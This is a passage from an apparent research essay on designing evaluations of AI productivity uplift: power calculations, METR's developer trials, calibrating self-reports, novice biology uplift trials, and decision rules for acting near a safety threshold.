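Here *s* is the standard deviation of log task time and *d* is the difference to detect. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

Suppose *s* is 0.8, so that a task one standard deviation above the average takes about 2.2 times as long as a typical one. A 20% reduction in time is a difference of ln(0.8), or −0.223. Then

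*n* = 2 × 7.85 × 0.64 ÷ 0.0498 ≈ 202

If people's forecasts explain half the variance in log time, the analyst can subtract that part and needs only half as many tasks:

| Reduction to detect | Tasks per condition | If forecasts explain half the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 906 | 453 |
| 20% | 202 | 101 |
| 30% | 79 | 40 |
| 50% | 21 | 11 |

Forecasts may predict task times only moderately well. In METR's first trial, their correlations with actual times were 0.59 and 0.64. If these correlations also held for log times, forecasts would explain 35% to 41% of the variance, and an evaluator would need 120 to 132 tasks per condition to detect a 20% reduction in task time.

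Tasks done by the same person are not independent, and none of these numbers is adjusted for that. Suppose 20 developers do about 20 tasks each, and the effect of AI varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale. The chance of detecting an average reduction of 20% with 202 tasks per condition then falls from 80% to about 69%. Clustering matters even more if the evaluator randomises people rather than tasks. If lasting differences between people account for a tenth of the variance in log time, and each person does 20 tasks, the trial needs 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, times as many tasks. That is about 586 tasks per condition, or 30 people in each group.

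The guidelines recommend a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which would raise the number of tasks needed from 202 to 343.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that studies of AI's effect on people should describe in detail how AI changes what participants do, rather than aim for statistical power, because regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. That is a good argument for a pilot, which can show where people get stuck and which outcomes are worth measuring. It is less convincing for an AI company whose policy depends on whether a speed-up exceeds a particular number. At a minimum, a small study should report how large an effect it could have detected, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends.

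### When people refuse to work without AI

After its second trial ran into trouble, METR listed six other ways to study developers' productivity:

| Method | What it improves | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | More people may agree to give up AI | A few days may not represent long projects |
| Fixed tasks | Participants cannot withhold the tasks AI helps most | The tasks may not resemble their own work |
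| Randomising developers | Less selection of tasks | More selection of people, and less precision |
| Observing ordinary work | Nobody has to give up AI | No measured time without AI |
| Better questionnaires | Cheap, and can ask about value | People still have to imagine working without AI |
| Testing agents on their own | Needs no human participants | Does not show how much time people save |

Short trials are the closest replacement for METR's original design because developers still work on their own tasks. But the burden of working without AI grows as AI improves. If AI does 20 hours of work in 2 hours, one comparison takes 20 hours of someone's time, however short the trial is meant to be.

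An evaluator who uses fixed tasks can reuse the same materials for each new model. A post on the forum LessWrong, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes a set of about 50 tasks, renewed every few months, and gives a rough guess of $10,000 for the cost of testing a new model. At the $50 an hour that METR paid in its second trial, $10,000 would pay for 200 hours of work, or four hours per task.

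By the formula above, 50 tasks per condition would be enough to detect a reduction of about 27% if forecasts explained half the variance. Such a trial could easily detect a doubling of speed, but it would miss most small differences between successive models. If the tasks stay the same for too long, developers may tune their models to them, or participants may learn the answers.

Observation covers far more work, but the time the work would have taken without AI has to be estimated. Tamkin and McCrory (2025), whose estimate METR discusses, found that people regularly used the chatbot Claude for tasks that made up about 11% of work, weighted by wages. They used AI models to estimate from transcripts that Claude cut the time these tasks took by 80%, a 5x speedup. The productivity gain is then about 0.11 × ln(5), or 17%.

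METR thinks this is probably too high. The 11% is made up of broad categories, such as preparing reports and correspondence, and people are most likely to ask Claude to do the parts it does quickly. The 5x speed-up may not apply to the rest of each category.

Questionnaires cannot avoid the imagined comparison, but researchers can design them more carefully. After its own survey, METR advised AI companies to ask about the value of people's work instead of their speed, and to question managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased. METR also asked how much pay people would give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median was 29% of salary, but METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit of AI at work and partly because an AI model estimated the salaries.

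One improvement METR suggests is to take AI away from some survey respondents for a month. Respondents would have a reason to answer honestly because they might lose the tool. If researchers chose who lost it at random and measured what both groups produced that month, the survey would also become a randomised trial.

An AI company with a limited budget could run a fixed-task trial for each major model and a short trial on its researchers' own work once or twice a year. A survey could then cover the rest of the staff, if the company also measured some of the people who answered it.

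### Measuring a sample of the people surveyed

In a calibration sub-study, the evaluator directly measures the time savings of some survey respondents. Suppose 200 engineers report that AI cuts their working time by 50% on average. The evaluator picks 40 of them at random and times each on about ten tasks with AI and ten without. With AI, these 40 take 25% less time on average.

The corrected average for all 200 is 25%, which is a speed-up of 1.3x instead of 2x. How precise it is depends on how much the measured savings vary. Suppose the engineers' true savings have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that timing only 20 tasks each adds noise of 20 points. The measured savings then have a standard deviation of √(15² + 20²), or 25 points, and the 95% interval for the average is

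25 ± 2.02 × 25 ÷ √40 = 25 ± 8

The average saving is therefore probably between 17% and 33%, well below the reported 50%.

The sub-study may say much less about individuals. Some engineers report saving 80% and others 20%, and it is tempting to subtract the 25-point gap from each answer. Whether that makes sense depends on how closely reports and measurements are related:

| Engineer's report | After subtracting 25 points | Best estimate if the correlation is 0.5 | Best estimate if they are unrelated |
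|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 20% | −5% | 10% | 25% |

(The third column assumes that reports vary as much as measurements.)

If reported and true savings are unrelated, an engineer's report does not help predict what that engineer saves. The best estimate is 25% for everyone, even though most engineers' true savings fall between −5% and 55%. No formula applied to the survey answers can identify which engineers save more or less.

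In that case the other 160 reports do not make the average more precise either. With a correlation of 0.5, they would narrow the interval from ±8 to about ±7 points.

Even a study of 40 people could not rule out a relationship. A measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.3, and noise in the timings would make any true relationship look weaker, as it may have done in San Francisco.

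The sub-study is also expensive, because 40 people doing 20 tasks each is 800 tasks, about as many as in METR's second trial. The correction is valid only if few of the 40 refuse. If those who gain most from AI drop out because they won't work without it, 25% is too low. The correction also applies only to the question and tools the evaluator tested, so the evaluator would need a new sub-study for a much better model.

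### Two trials with novices in biology

Many of these design problems also arise when an evaluation measures whether people succeed at a task instead of how long they take. AI companies worry that their models could help untrained people misuse biology, and researchers have run trials to measure how much AI help improves novices' performance. In early 2025, AI models had begun to outperform experts on biology benchmarks, but METR (2026) notes that it was unclear how much this would help a novice in a real laboratory.

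Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet with or without AI models. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, 5.2% of those with AI completed the main sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The difference was not significant.

The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% and 19%. Experts and skilled forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 27% and 12%. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. A larger pilot might have revealed this problem in time to choose easier tasks or make partial progress the main outcome.

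Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The AI users' growing doubts fit the result, but the published comparison is between groups, so it does not show whether the participants who rated AI most highly did best.

The null result, from mid-2025, is also poor evidence that today's models would not help. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues reanalyzed the trial and found that its models often gave wrong advice and that 2026 models are more accurate.

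*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks rose from about 5% to 17%, or about 3.4x, when they could use AI. The headline figure of 4.16x is an odds ratio. Assignment was only partly random, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI.

Both groups were overconfident. When participants said they were 100% sure, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%. People can also benefit from AI and misjudge how it helped them. Participants tended to value AI most for explanations and finding information, and only 12% rated help with spotting errors as most useful, but Zhang and colleagues think correcting errors explains more of the improvement.

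### Whether clinic findings apply to AI research

Researchers at AI companies probably overestimate how much time AI saves them. Like doctors, they have to imagine the work without AI, and they may mistake lower effort for saved time. The developers in METR's first trial also overestimated their savings.

On the other hand, AI may save researchers so much time that misjudging the amount matters less. A doctor could easily fail to notice that AI saved a minute on a note, but a researcher whose agent finishes a week's work overnight will know that AI saved time. Participants in the trial by Nadgir and colleagues roughly doubled their speed on a real research task. Kwa (2026) argues that the growth in Anthropic's code implies a researcher speed-up of more than 2x from coding agents alone, assuming each line is as useful as before.

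When AI saves a lot of time, it is obvious that it helped, but not how much. Someone may not know whether a project would have taken two weeks or six without it. Long projects are also harder to imagine in detail than writing a clinical note, and a researcher completes too few of them to learn from comparing them.

The outputs of clinical work and AI research differ even more. Unlike a clinical note, a research project can change direction when experiments become easier to run, and an experiment that nobody would have run by hand may be worthless or may lead to a discovery. Clinic studies offer little guidance on this problem, which may be the larger source of error in measuring how much AI speeds up AI research.

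It would therefore be a mistake to correct researchers' reports with a number from another setting. Suppose researchers say that AI makes them four times as fast, a time saving of 75%. If doctors in some clinic reported three times their true saving, dividing by three would reduce the 75% to 25%, or a speedup of 1.3x. Subtracting the 39-point gap between reported and measured savings in METR's first trial would instead leave 36%, or 1.6x. The evidence doesn't favour either correction for work with current agents. The earlier studies do show that an evaluation needs a comparison group, a record of all the time spent, and self-reports from the same people whose time is recorded.

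### The cost of being wrong near a safety threshold

According to the guidelines, overestimating what AI can do may lead to hasty deployment, overreliance and a loss of trust, while underestimating it may lead to complacency and too little investment in safety. Near a threshold for AI research, a company that underestimates the speed-up may continue without the safeguards its own policy requires. If it overestimates the speed-up, it may delay useful work and pay for protections it does not yet need. Repeated false alarms could also make staff take the threshold less seriously.

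The direction of the likely error depends on the flaw in the evaluation:

| Flaw | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| People withhold the tasks that AI helps most | Too low |
| Only work without AI reaches the time limit | Too low |
| The control group uses some AI | Too low |
| The clock stops before review and repairs | Too high |
| Reviewers accept worse work when people use AI | Too high |
| Reports replace measurements | Usually too high |

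A hospital deciding whether to buy a scribe should worry most about the last three. The first three are more dangerous for an AI company near a threshold because they make the situation look safer than it is, so being sceptical of self-reports is not always the cautious position.

The two costs can be combined into a simple rule. A company should act as if it has crossed the threshold when

chance of having crossed it > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

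If missing a true crossing of the threshold would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once the chance of a crossing exceeds 10%. Suppose the threshold is 2x and the company's best estimate of the speed-up is 1.7x, with an interval from 1.3x to 2.2x. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a log scale, the chance that the true speed-up is above 2x is about 11%, so the company should act even though its best estimate is below the threshold. If a miss were only four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off would be 20% and the company could wait.

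The costs are hard to estimate, but people can discuss them before they know the result. In a similar exercise for biology, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Before running its evaluation, an AI company could likewise publish what it would do if it found a speedup of 1.5x, 2x or 3x.

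The trial also has to be large enough. A very small trial would probably fail to find a speed-up above 2x whatever the true speed-up was, so failing to find one is not evidence that the speed-up is below 2x. Showing that requires the whole confidence interval to lie under 2x. If the true speed-up were 1.7x, an evaluator would need about 381 tasks per condition for an 80% chance of getting such an interval, assuming the same variation in task times as before and again ignoring clustering. The closer the true speed-up is to 2x, the more tasks the evaluator needs, and at some point adopting the safeguards becomes cheaper than proving that they are unnecessary.
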